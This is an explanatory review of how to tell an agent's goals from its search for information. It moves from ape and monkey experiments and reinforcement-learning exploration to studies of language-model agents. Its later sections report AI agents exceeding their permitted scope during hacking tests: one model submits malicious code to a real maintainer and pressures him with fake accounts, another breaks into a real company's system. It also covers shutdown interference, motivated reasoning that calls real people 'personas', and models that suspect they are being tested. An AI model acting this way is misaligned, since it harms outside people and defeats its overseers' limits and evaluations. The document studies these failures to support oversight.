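
Animals sometimes seek information because they need it to make a choice. *The Information-Seeking Paradigm* (Marsh, 2019) reviews a test that Call and Carpenter introduced in 2001. An experimenter hides a prize in one of two opaque tubes, and a chimpanzee, orangutan or young child may pick one. The participant watches the hiding on half the trials, and a screen blocks the view on the rest. In both cases, the participant can bend down and look into the tubes before choosing.

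Apes and children looked much more often when they hadn't seen where the prize went. This suggests that they looked in order to choose correctly, but critics have proposed simpler explanations:

- The sight of food may be a reward in itself, so the animal looks because it enjoys seeing the prize.
- An animal without food may just keep foraging until it finds some.
- An animal that knows where the prize is may reach for it at once, and so never get round to looking. When it doesn't know, nothing stops it from looking about.

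Some apes and children looked into one tube, found it empty, and chose the other without checking it. An animal that wanted to see food, or that kept searching until it found food, should have looked into the second tube as well. The pleasure of seeing food also doesn't explain why animals rarely look when they have watched the food being hidden, since looking would let them see it just as well.

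They still look occasionally on those trials, and more often when the food is better. This counts against the idea that a strong urge to reach suppresses looking, because tastier food should strengthen the urge. A useful check would produce the same pattern, since looking is worth more when the reward is larger, as it was when the payments in the box game doubled. But better food is also nicer to look at, so this result alone doesn't refute the idea that animals enjoy the sight. Apes also look more when they would lose more by making a mistake and when they have had to wait after the food was hidden, which fits a need to check better than it fits enjoyment.

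Researchers have since used tests that don't involve finding food. Great apes that needed a tool of a certain length or shape inspected the tools more often when they hadn't already been shown them. In a computer task, rhesus monkeys had to identify a picture behind several blocks, only one of which covered the part they needed to see. They kept removing blocks until they had removed that one. No food was in sight during the task, so neither enjoying the sight of food nor searching for it explains why they kept going.

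Monkeys are less likely to skip an unnecessary look when they have to infer where the food is. If an experimenter shows them that one of two places is empty, they can infer that the food is in the other, and they choose it correctly when they have no chance to look. Given the chance, they look anyway, whereas some great apes go straight to the food. Marsh asks whether monkeys know what they have seen but not what they have inferred. They may also enjoy seeing the food, or be slightly unsure and look because it takes little effort. Making the look more laborious would help to tell these explanations apart. A monkey that is almost sure should soon stop looking, while one that likes the sight of food should keep looking despite the effort.

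## Do trained AI agents explore in ways that could mislead an observer?

Someone studying why a trained AI agent explores has an advantage over a psychologist, who has to guess why a starling or a monkey looks around, because the agent's developers chose the rewards and the randomness that shaped it. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. It has to explore unfamiliar actions to find good ones, and some of that exploring may remain in the finished agent.

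### Where a trained agent's exploration comes from

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to make some of its actions random. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and otherwise picks one at random. *OLIVIA* (2026), which adds exploration to language-model agents, notes that these random picks ignore the agent's situation. Developers often turn the randomness off during evaluation, so it mainly misleads people who watch the agent during training.

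Suppose an agent with three options picks at random in one choice out of five and otherwise picks the best option. It takes the best option 87% of the time and each of the others 7% of the time, whether they are slightly worse or disastrous. An observer who assumes softmax choice with α at 1 would infer that both of the other options are about 2.6 points worse than the best.

Developers can also reward an agent for exploring, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states or for seeing things it failed to predict. They may drop the bonus after training, but the policy it shaped remains. Suppose a developer trains an agent on the box game, tells it in every round what Box B holds, and adds 2 points for each visit to the window. The trained agent will keep visiting the window, although the bonus is gone and it has nothing to find out there. An observer who infers that the agent values the window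 is right about what the training rewarded, but not about what the developer wanted the agent to do.

A bonus for exploring doesn't always make an agent look for information. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) imagine a machine whose alarm either rings once, at a time the agent can't predict, or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display turns off. In play mode, the display stays on and shows random digits and colours when the agent presses buttons, according to a rule the agent already knows.

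The best policy for earning a reward for surprising observations provably always skips the inspection. The best policy for a bonus for rarely seen observations also skips it, if the scoring covers at least 64 steps. The same is true of a reward for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it sees later. It would be closer to the truth to say that an agent pressing buttons all day likes the display, though an observer might think it was trying to work out how the display behaves. These results concern the best possible policies, so an imperfectly trained agent might act differently.

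An agent can also learn to explore without randomness or bonuses. In meta-reinforcement learning, developers train an agent with a memory on many different tasks, and it may learn to sample its options at the start of each one because doing so earns more reward. If each episode of the box game lasts five rounds and B's contents stay the same throughout, always taking A earns 30 points, while opening B first and then using the better box averages 37. Training will therefore favour opening B first, and the agent will do so in every new episode, even after training has ended.

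An observer who saw only the opening choices would think the agent preferred B. Telling the agent what B holds might not correct this mistake, because an agent that was never told this in training might still open B first out of habit.

Language-model agents can learn to search from task rewards alone. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves text to answer questions and is rewarded only for correct answers. A small bonus for finding passages that no other attempt had retrieved did not appear necessary, although the training run with the bonus stopped at step 700 of 1,000. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), however, agents trained only on tasks gained little from a separate exploration phase before the task, and some did worse. Agents trained with rewards for exploring consistently benefited from that phase.

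*Learning to Explore* (2026) comes closest to rewarding the value of information. It credits exploration only when the expected payoff after exploring, multiplied by γ² to account for the delay, exceeds the expected payoff of acting immediately. If γ is 0.9, an agent with a 70% chance of success should explore only if that would raise its chance above 86%. POMDP-based methods for inferring goals assume an agent much like this one, but many language-model agents have not been trained this way.

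### What a language model knows about a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI, could reach a goal square on a grid drawn in text, making one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floor to mazes. The model chose a best move about 87% of the time on average, from 100% on open grids to 67% in the densest mazes.

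To find out whether the bad moves came from misreading the grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity. The probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares and, on average, placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map the probe had decoded. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on this map.

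This suggests that the model often moved badly because its internal map of the grid was blurred, not because it wasn't pursuing the goal. But the probe also makes mistakes, and on open ground two of the four moves are often equally good, so even a wrong map will make some bad moves look right. Over all moves, 82.5% of the model's choices fit the decoded map, while 87% fit the real grid. Arghal and colleagues think the decoded map did worse because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. They also found that altering the activity at the places the probe read, one layer at a time, did not change the model's moves, so the model may not use the map in the form the probe recovers.

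The researchers had told the model its goal, so they checked whether its moves fitted that goal instead of inferring one. Some grids also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few bad moves were towards it. When two routes to the goal were equally short and the key was on one of them, the model collected it 67% of the time. An observer might conclude that the key was one of the model's goals, or that the model was testing whether the key was useful. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

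In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that language models explored less when the options in a bandit task had informative names. This helped when the names matched the rewards and did a lot of harm when they didn't. An observer could easily mistake a choice influenced by an option's name for a preference based on experience.

The model in the grid study could see the whole grid at every step, so it had no need to explore. The researchers chose this design partly to keep exploration from confusing their results. They had first tried hiding each square until the model came within three squares of it. Under that design, the model retraced its steps for no reason, ran into walls and headed for dead ends that had already been revealed. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also backtracked needlessly and went to known dead ends. Both models' written reasoning was mostly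 about the next step and almost never about past moves. An observer who assumed the models searched well would have to suppose they valued something about the dead ends.

### Right beliefs and wrong moves

Some of the same researchers went on to estimate the model's values as well as its beliefs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) again used gpt-oss-20b, recording 3,194 decisions in a single grid where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. Their probes gave probabilities for the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate what the model valued, they used a simple form of IRL that gives each state a value and assumes softmax choice among the states one move away.

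They then divided the model's losses into two parts:

```
expected loss = belief–action gap + value of knowing the state
```

In the box game, an agent that takes B without looking can expect 5 points. It could have expected 6 by taking A, or 8 if it had known what B held. Its expected loss is 3 points, of which 2 come from not knowing what B held and 1, the belief–action gap, comes from choosing badly given what it knew.

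The researchers compared the moves the model made after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to answer at once:

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.21 | 0.31 |

After reasoning, the model's moves agreed better with the beliefs the probe decoded from it, even though those beliefs had become vaguer. On states outside the probe's training data, the probe identified the agent's exact position 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards.

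The calculation separates ignorance from bad choices, but it is less successful at separating ignorance from a lack of motivation. The IRL step assumes that the model knew its true state. If the model went the wrong way because it misjudged its position, the method would treat the mistake as evidence of what it valued, the same error an observer makes by ignoring beliefs. The inferred values also predicted new moves poorly, getting 29% right without reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Because the whole grid was visible, the value of knowing the state doesn't refer to information the model could have gained by exploring.

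Asking the model about its surroundings gave more direct evidence. In three cases it moved into a wall, although it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked 682 changes in the model's preferred move during its reasoning. In only 14 of them did any of its answers about the current state change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The separate questions may have brought out facts that the model had not considered when it chose its move. Even so, an agent can apparently have information that its goal requires and still not use it.

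### Do language-model agents investigate?

In a position paper, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore at random and do not investigate. A model's weights stay fixed while it works. New observations change the text it responds to but not how it responds, and settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, only change how it samples. They would reserve the word "curiosity" for agents that do the following:

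- predict how the environment will respond to their actions
- improve those predictions from what they observe during the task
- choose actions because they expect to learn from them
- keep what they have learned after the original observations have dropped out of the text the model can see
- choose for themselves what to investigate, if the task is open-ended

Under these criteria, an agent can count as curious while investigating a question that someone else has set. Psychologists mean something different by curiosity when they ask whether a monkey wants information it can't use. Amayuelas and colleagues name a few systems that come close to meeting these criteria, such as WorldLLM, which keeps written hypotheses about its environment and looks for observations that those hypotheses predict badly.

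They also propose tests that do not require looking inside the agent. To find out whether an agent acts in order to learn, a researcher can offer it actions that are about equally useful for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when the researcher removes whatever signal rewards learning.

However, a model with fixed weights can still explore in a directed way. The upper-confidence rule is also fixed, yet it steers an agent towards what it knows least about because it uses the record of past choices. A language model can read such a record too. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a growing record can improve a model's predictions, but object that this doesn't by itself make the model choose actions for what they would reveal. For computation hidden inside a model, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is a weaker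 claim than their title suggests.

Some experiments have found directed exploration in language models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek two bandit tasks that people had already done. When the models reasoned before choosing, they combined random and directed exploration, and in the simple two-option task they showed about as much of each as people did. They did worse than people with four options whose rewards kept changing. An observer who assumed softmax choice would mistake some of this directed exploration for liking the chosen option, as they would with people.

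An observer may not be able to tell from a model's reasoning whether it is exploring. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models often wrote that they intended to explore but tended to avoid uncertain options. On two of three measures, the stated intention had no detectable relationship with how much the models explored. The relationship became positive on all three when the models had a tool that estimated their uncertainty.

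### Choosing what to learn

Most tests of AI agents give the agent a goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let five models choose their own goals and compared them with 175 people. The game had six potions with unknown recipes. On each of 144 turns, the player picked a potion to attempt, chose ingredients in order and found out whether the recipe was right. Players then took a test on all the potions, which they had not been told to expect.

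| Player | Attempted the same potion as on the last turn | Correct while learning | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 usually found one potion recipe and kept making that potion. Its median test score was 17%, the score for knowing one potion in six. An observer could wrongly conclude that it strongly preferred that potion.

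In all 50 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's games, its favourite potion was the first on the list. The researchers had varied which potion came first, so the model favoured a position on the list rather than a particular potion. An observer needs this kind of control. To someone who watched only a single game, and so lacked it, the model would seem even more devoted to its potion, since it kept attempting the same one while almost always getting it wrong.

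If an agent thinks the aim is to brew a correct potion on every turn, repeating a success is sensible, so the repetition doesn't prove that the models had no interest in learning. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference to GPT-5's rate of repetition, but Qwen3's fell from 94% to 69% and Gemini's from 53% to 30%. Telling the models about the test would be a better check, because it would give them a reason to learn the other recipes.

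### When an agent overlooks what it needs

An observer who allows for the value of information can still err by assuming that the agent searches well. Suppose an agent in the box game wants the points and doesn't know what B holds, but notices the window in only 37% of rounds. When it notices, it visits 73% of the time, so it visits in 27% of all rounds. An agent that didn't care about the boxes would visit just as often because of softmax noise alone. An observer who assumes that the agent always considers the window will therefore mistake poor search for indifference.

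Pointing the window out to the agent at the start of each round would reveal the difference, because the agent that wants the points would then visit it in 73% of rounds, while the indifferent one would still visit in 27%. The observer could also watch which box the agent takes when it doesn't look. An agent that wants points takes A, while an indifferent one is equally likely to take either box.

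Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, showed that a language-model agent can overlook useful information it has encountered. They added a command to AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks such as managing emails and calendars, and stated in its description that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b encountered the description in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

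Under the softmax rule with α = 1, an agent that didn't care about the task and lost 1 point by running the command would still run it 27% of the time. An observer who assumed the agent had taken in what it saw would have to conclude that it was trying to fail, yet the same agent solved about 40% of the original tasks without help.

The agent might have avoided the solution because using it seemed like cheating. Engländer and colleagues checked this by having another model classify the agents' reasoning in runs where an agent saw a solution and didn't use it. The classifying model found no case of an agent suspecting a trap, and few of an agent saying it preferred its own approach. In most runs the reasoning either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it in passing. This evidence isn't conclusive, because written reasoning can leave out why a model acts.

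The researchers then drew the agent's attention to the solution. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of runs. When the researchers asked it, on first seeing the file, whether anything it had observed could be relevant, the figure rose to 53%. When they instructed it to run the file, it did so in 95% of runs, and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%. The instruction gives the agent a new reason to run the file, so the increase after the question is better evidence that the agent already had the goal of succeeding.

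Changing the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 made almost no difference, so a lack of randomness doesn't explain why the model ignored the solutions. Going from a little reasoning to a lot raised the share of runs in which the model used the solution from 11% to 37%. An observer who attributed every change in behaviour to a change in goals would conclude that the agent now cared more about succeeding, when it had only reasoned for longer.

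To avoid this error, the observer needs to know how well the agent searches, which is easiest to measure on tasks where its goal is clear. gpt-oss-120b used 46% of the solutions it had seen on Terminal-Bench but fewer than 1% on AppWorld, so the observer would have to measure the agent's search separately for each kind of task.

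## How do investigators test why an AI agent looked where it was not asked to?

A company asks a coding agent to fix a fault in one program. The agent lists several other folders, opens a settings file that nobody mentioned and tries a password it finds there. A log records how often it took these actions but not why. The agent may not have known where the faulty code was, or it may have been finding out what it was allowed to open. It may have known that a folder was off limits and opened it anyway to finish the job. Or it may have wanted something in the folder unrelated to the job.

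Supplying the answer beforehand can separate these explanations, as it does in animal experiments:

| Why the agent opened the folder | Told that the faulty code is elsewhere | Told that the folder is off limits | Given a permitted way to finish or give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find the code | Stops | Looks elsewhere | Stops |
| To find out whether it may | Has less reason to check | Stops | Has less reason to check |
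| To finish the job whatever the rules | Stops, if the code was all it needed | Carries on | Stops |
| To get something unrelated to the job | Carries on | May carry on | Carries on |

Unlike psychologists, investigators of AI agents can also take the record of a run up to the moment of interest, change one fact in it, and run the same model from there dozens of times.

### Telling the agent that its target is real

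In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had not told the models to stay off it.

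Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

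In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the exercise had invented them. If it believed this, it was pursuing its assigned task and was mistaken about whether the people were real, but if it didn't, it was willing to attack strangers to finish the task. Axios reported that AISI's researchers did not know at first how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

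Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used replays to test why the model looked where it was not asked to. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. The model continued for up to 50 turns while a program with no internet access simulated the responses to its actions. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

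After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 facts, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting runs in which it only prepared to attack. The true rate is therefore unlikely to be below 88%.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three concerning, but the other 22 are also evidence about the model's goal. A wish to harm this particular maintainer would have been just as strong after the prohibition, so the drop suggests that the attack was a means to something else, most likely the assigned task. The drop is weaker evidence against a wish to harm the maintainer that the model would give up when ordered to.

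These replays count heavily against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. They don't show that it had the maintainer's being real in mind while it worked. A model can answer a direct question correctly without using the answer when it acts, as with the model that walked into walls it could correctly describe. Of the runs in which models attacked, between 11% and 57% included any reasoning about harm to real people or systems, depending on the model.

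The results also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they answered yes. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

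The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were also poor. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this motivated reasoning. If they are right, the plan partly produced the stated belief, and an observer who treated that belief as the cause of the attack would be mistaking an effect for a cause.

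### Real, or permitted?

An agent can correctly believe that its target is real but be wrong about whether it is allowed to access it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four other incidents, in which the instructions told Claude models that they had no internet access but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name in a fictional company's system. After failing for a long time, it found a real company with nearly the same name and broke into that company's system.

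Opus 4.7 described the company as real in its own reasoning, so the researchers varied what it knew about permission too:

| Change to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business is years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

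After the notice, nearly all of the agent's remaining activity was read-only, so the information that mattered to it was about permission. But it had not been looking for that information. It raised the question of ownership or authorisation in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays, and otherwise assumed that a system it could reach, with the right name, was part of the exercise. The replays therefore give little support for the generous interpretation that its first attempts to get in were checks on what it was allowed to do.

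Mythos 5 also caused one of these incidents by uploading malicious software to a public code library. The researchers replayed the moment just before it committed to this plan. When given evidence that the internet was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without this evidence.

The agent behaved differently when Anthropic added a line to the latest output saying that the machine it had reached was on the public internet and not a replica. It then never uploaded the software by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. In AISI's test, by contrast, 16 added facts made no difference. Placement may explain part of the difference, since AISI put its facts in a summary of past work rather than in the latest output.

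Another of the company's tests supports this explanation. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, and varied how many turns it took between the reminder and the harmful step:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It complicates any test that supplies the answer beforehand, because the answer can come too early to affect the action. An investigator who placed the reminder three turns before the action would find that it usually didn't change the model's behavior, and might conclude that the model's goals didn't include staying within the limits of its task. To guard against this error, the investigator can vary how many turns before the action the reminder appears.

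### When the search serves the task

In a third incident, an unreleased research model did look around to find something out. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. It then tested at length whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded it was inside a sealed replica, assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets, and broke into them.

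The model had read the evidence badly. When the researchers showed its observations one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 66% of the observations pointed to the real internet. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had interpreted only 31% that way. When the researchers replayed the period of testing, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When they gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked those machines, but it always went on to search for another target that might be simulated.

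The researchers also changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they replayed the model from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns in every run. From the later point where it was deliberating about the internet, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. An agent that wanted something on the neighbouring machines would have had little reason to leave, so this is good evidence that the search served the assigned task. Momentum may again explain the lower rate at the later point.

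In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed. It tried seven more times during the run, without success, and between attempts it explored its surroundings and broke into someone else's system. An investigator who only counted the files it opened and the passwords it collected might conclude that it wanted access, but its repeated attempts to quit suggest it would have stopped much earlier if it could.

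A single run can also make an agent's restraint look more reliable than it is. Near the end of its run, the research model recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In replays from that moment, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when the real name was replaced with a fictitious one, and always did when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. Even inserting neutral text raised the rate to 14%, so some of the effect of inserting text into a model's reasoning comes from the interruption.

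All these replays start partway through a run, after the model has formed a plan and often done some harm. They can show what would have changed its next steps, but not why it chose that path in the first place. The replies it receives are also invented, and other models do most of the classifying. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between versions of a replay more than any single rate.

### Looking is common and says little

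To see how agents behave from the start of a run, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. All eight models they tested frequently investigated outsiders who had nothing to do with the exercise. They differed enormously in what they did next:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
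|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

An investigator who saw only the early exploration could not have told Mythos 5 from Opus 5.5. The two models at 0% gave different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about obstacles, so it might go further where the obstacles are lower, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the attack would be wrong or outside its task. Rerunning the exercise without the obstacles would test this better than reading the models' reasons. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of room for text before it ran out of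 turns.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

Conflicting instructions can also make an agent appear to have a goal of its own. The research group Palisade gave models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown, which could indicate a goal of self-preservation.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, looked for a simpler explanation for the shutdown resistance. They found that the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main task. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the model stopped resisting. The same clarification also ended the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

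A desire to keep running would have given the models the same motive under either wording. Such a desire isn't needed to explain the result of this experiment, but the result doesn't rule it out, because a weak desire could give way to a clear order. Mythos 5 is a less clear case because it continued in a few runs even after an explicit prohibition.

### First visits and settled choices

Researchers sometimes study a model's preferences by letting it explore freely. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they preferred with where they went in a virtual environment and which conversation topics they picked. They also tested how costs and rewards affected the models' behaviour. The models' statements and choices often agreed, though more closely in some models than in others.

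Exploration can hide a model's preferences at the start of a test. Suppose a model can enter four rooms, each about a different subject, without knowing what is in them. It looks into each room once and then keeps returning to the one it likes best. After four moves, every room has had one visit and the model seems to have no preference. After 20 moves, its favourite has had 17 visits. The researcher can ignore all visits until the model has seen every room, or describe the rooms in advance so that the model has less to find out.

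Returning to a room doesn't always mean the model has settled on it, either. If the room offers something new to read each time, the model may be going back for information. If it always enters the first room on the list, it may be following the list's order, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with its potions.

Penalties for entering a room are most informative once the model knows what each room holds. A model that accepts a penalty to enter an unfamiliar room may be doing so to find out what is there. If it accepts the same penalty to enter a room whose unchanging contents it has already seen, curiosity about the contents is no longer a good explanation.

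### Suspicion of being tested

The experimenter can tell an agent where a file is, whether a person is real, or what a room contains, but it is much harder to settle whether the agent is being tested. An agent that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people, while one that thinks someone is grading its conduct may behave better than usual.

In AISI's 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main incident replays. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of its conduct) in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Anthropic models attacked far less and suspected such a test far more, so the researchers can't say with confidence how much of the improvement is real.

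In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Each time, the model had treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. It was right, so this exercise can't distinguish an agent that attacks only what it sincerely believes is fake from one that calls things fake in order to attack them.

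An agent's leftover suspicion that its target is simulated can also hide a real effect. Suppose an agent attacks 60% of the time when it thinks the target is simulated and 10% of the time when it thinks the target is real. In 90% of runs, it initially thinks the target is simulated, so its overall attack rate is 55%. The experimenter adds evidence that the target is real, but the agent still thinks the target is simulated in 80% of runs. The attack rate falls to 50%, a drop that nobody would notice in a small study. The experimenter concludes that the agent doesn't care whether the target is real, but it does care a good deal and was usually not convinced by the evidence.

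This could explain the 25 attacks out of 25 only if Mythos 5 was still almost certain that the maintainer was simulated, despite what it said when asked. But its answers are not a perfect guide to what it believed. In the earlier incident, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question included a promise that the operators would not read the reply.

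Telling the agent that it is in a simulation doesn't solve the problem, because it can then no longer show what it would do to real people. Telling it that everything is real would be false, and a capable agent may find that out. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent inside one of its closed test environments had identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Some unrequested looking around may therefore be an attempt to work out whether a test is under way. This would continue after the agent had learned where its files were, so investigators could mistake it for interest in something unrelated to the job.

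Models also sometimes express this suspicion in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for internal traffic that was not a test. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning.

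## When can behaviour alone not separate a goal from a search for information?

An observer who can't run replays or supply facts has only the agent's behaviour to go on, and sometimes watching for longer doesn't help. This happens even in the box game if the observer doesn't know how likely the agent thinks Box B is to be full.

### Belief against liking

Call that probability p. Box A pays 6 points and a full Box B pays 10, so an agent that doesn't look can expect 6 or 10p, whichever is larger. An agent that looks gets 10 with probability p and 6 otherwise, which averages 6 + 4p. The value of looking is the difference:

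```
value of looking = 4p        if p is 0.6 or less
                 = 6 − 6p    if p is more than 0.6
```

It peaks at 2.4 points when p is 0.6.

Suppose the agent always does what is best for it. It loses 1 point by walking to the window, so a visit shows only that the value of looking plus any liking for the window is more than 1 point. If the agent has no feelings about the window, p must be between 25% and 83%. If it likes the window by more than 1 point, p could be anything.

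An observer can learn more from an agent that makes softmax choices, by measuring how often it visits the window. With α at 1, a visit rate of 73% means that the value of looking and the agent's liking for the window add up to 2 points. The agent could give B even odds and not care about the window, give B a 25% chance and like the window by 1 point, or be sure that B is empty and like the window by 2 points. More rounds would make the estimate of the total more precise, but they would not show how much comes from each.

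The agent's choice of box helps a little. An agent that takes A whenever it skips the window must have p below 0.6, but every value in that range still fits the behaviour when paired with a suitable liking for the view. Taking the better box after a visit to the window doesn't help, because an agent that came for the view will also use what it sees.

The observer can do better by assuming that the agent learns. B is full in half the rounds, so an agent that initially gives it a 10% chance should soon raise that estimate. If the initial estimate carries as much weight as ten rounds of experience, seeing B full on 8 of 15 visits raises p to 36%. Looking is then worth 1.4 points instead of 0.4, and an agent that also values the view from the window at 1.6 points should now visit 88% of the time, up from 73%. An agent that gave B even odds from the start should keep visiting about 73% of the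 time. A rising rate therefore suggests that the agent's initial belief was wrong, although growing fonder of the view would produce the same rise.

### Which further observations help?

One way to measure the agent's belief is to shut the window and vary how many points A gives. The agent should take B as long as A gives fewer than 10p points, so if it switches to A at 5 points, it believes p is 50%. Looking is then worth 2 points, which fully explains a 73% visit rate without any liking. This works only if the agent values a gamble at its average outcome. A cautious agent with the same belief might switch at 4 points. The observer would then put p at 40%, value the information at 1.6 points, and wrongly attribute the remaining 0.4 points to liking.

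If the observer doesn't know α, changing the penalty for the walk can help. With a 1-point penalty, a 73% visit rate fits an agent with an α of 1 and a total of 2 points, but it also fits one with an α of 10 and a total of 1.1 points. If the penalty rises to 2 points, the first agent visits half the time and the second almost never, though the observer still can't separate belief from liking.

Changing how useful the information is does separate them. Here are five agents that all visit in 73% of rounds when A pays 6:

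| Chance the agent gives B of being full | Liking for the window | Visits if A pays 8 | Visits if A pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 25% | 1 | 62% | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 60% | −0.4 | 45% | 20% |
| 90% | 1.4 | 77% | 60% |

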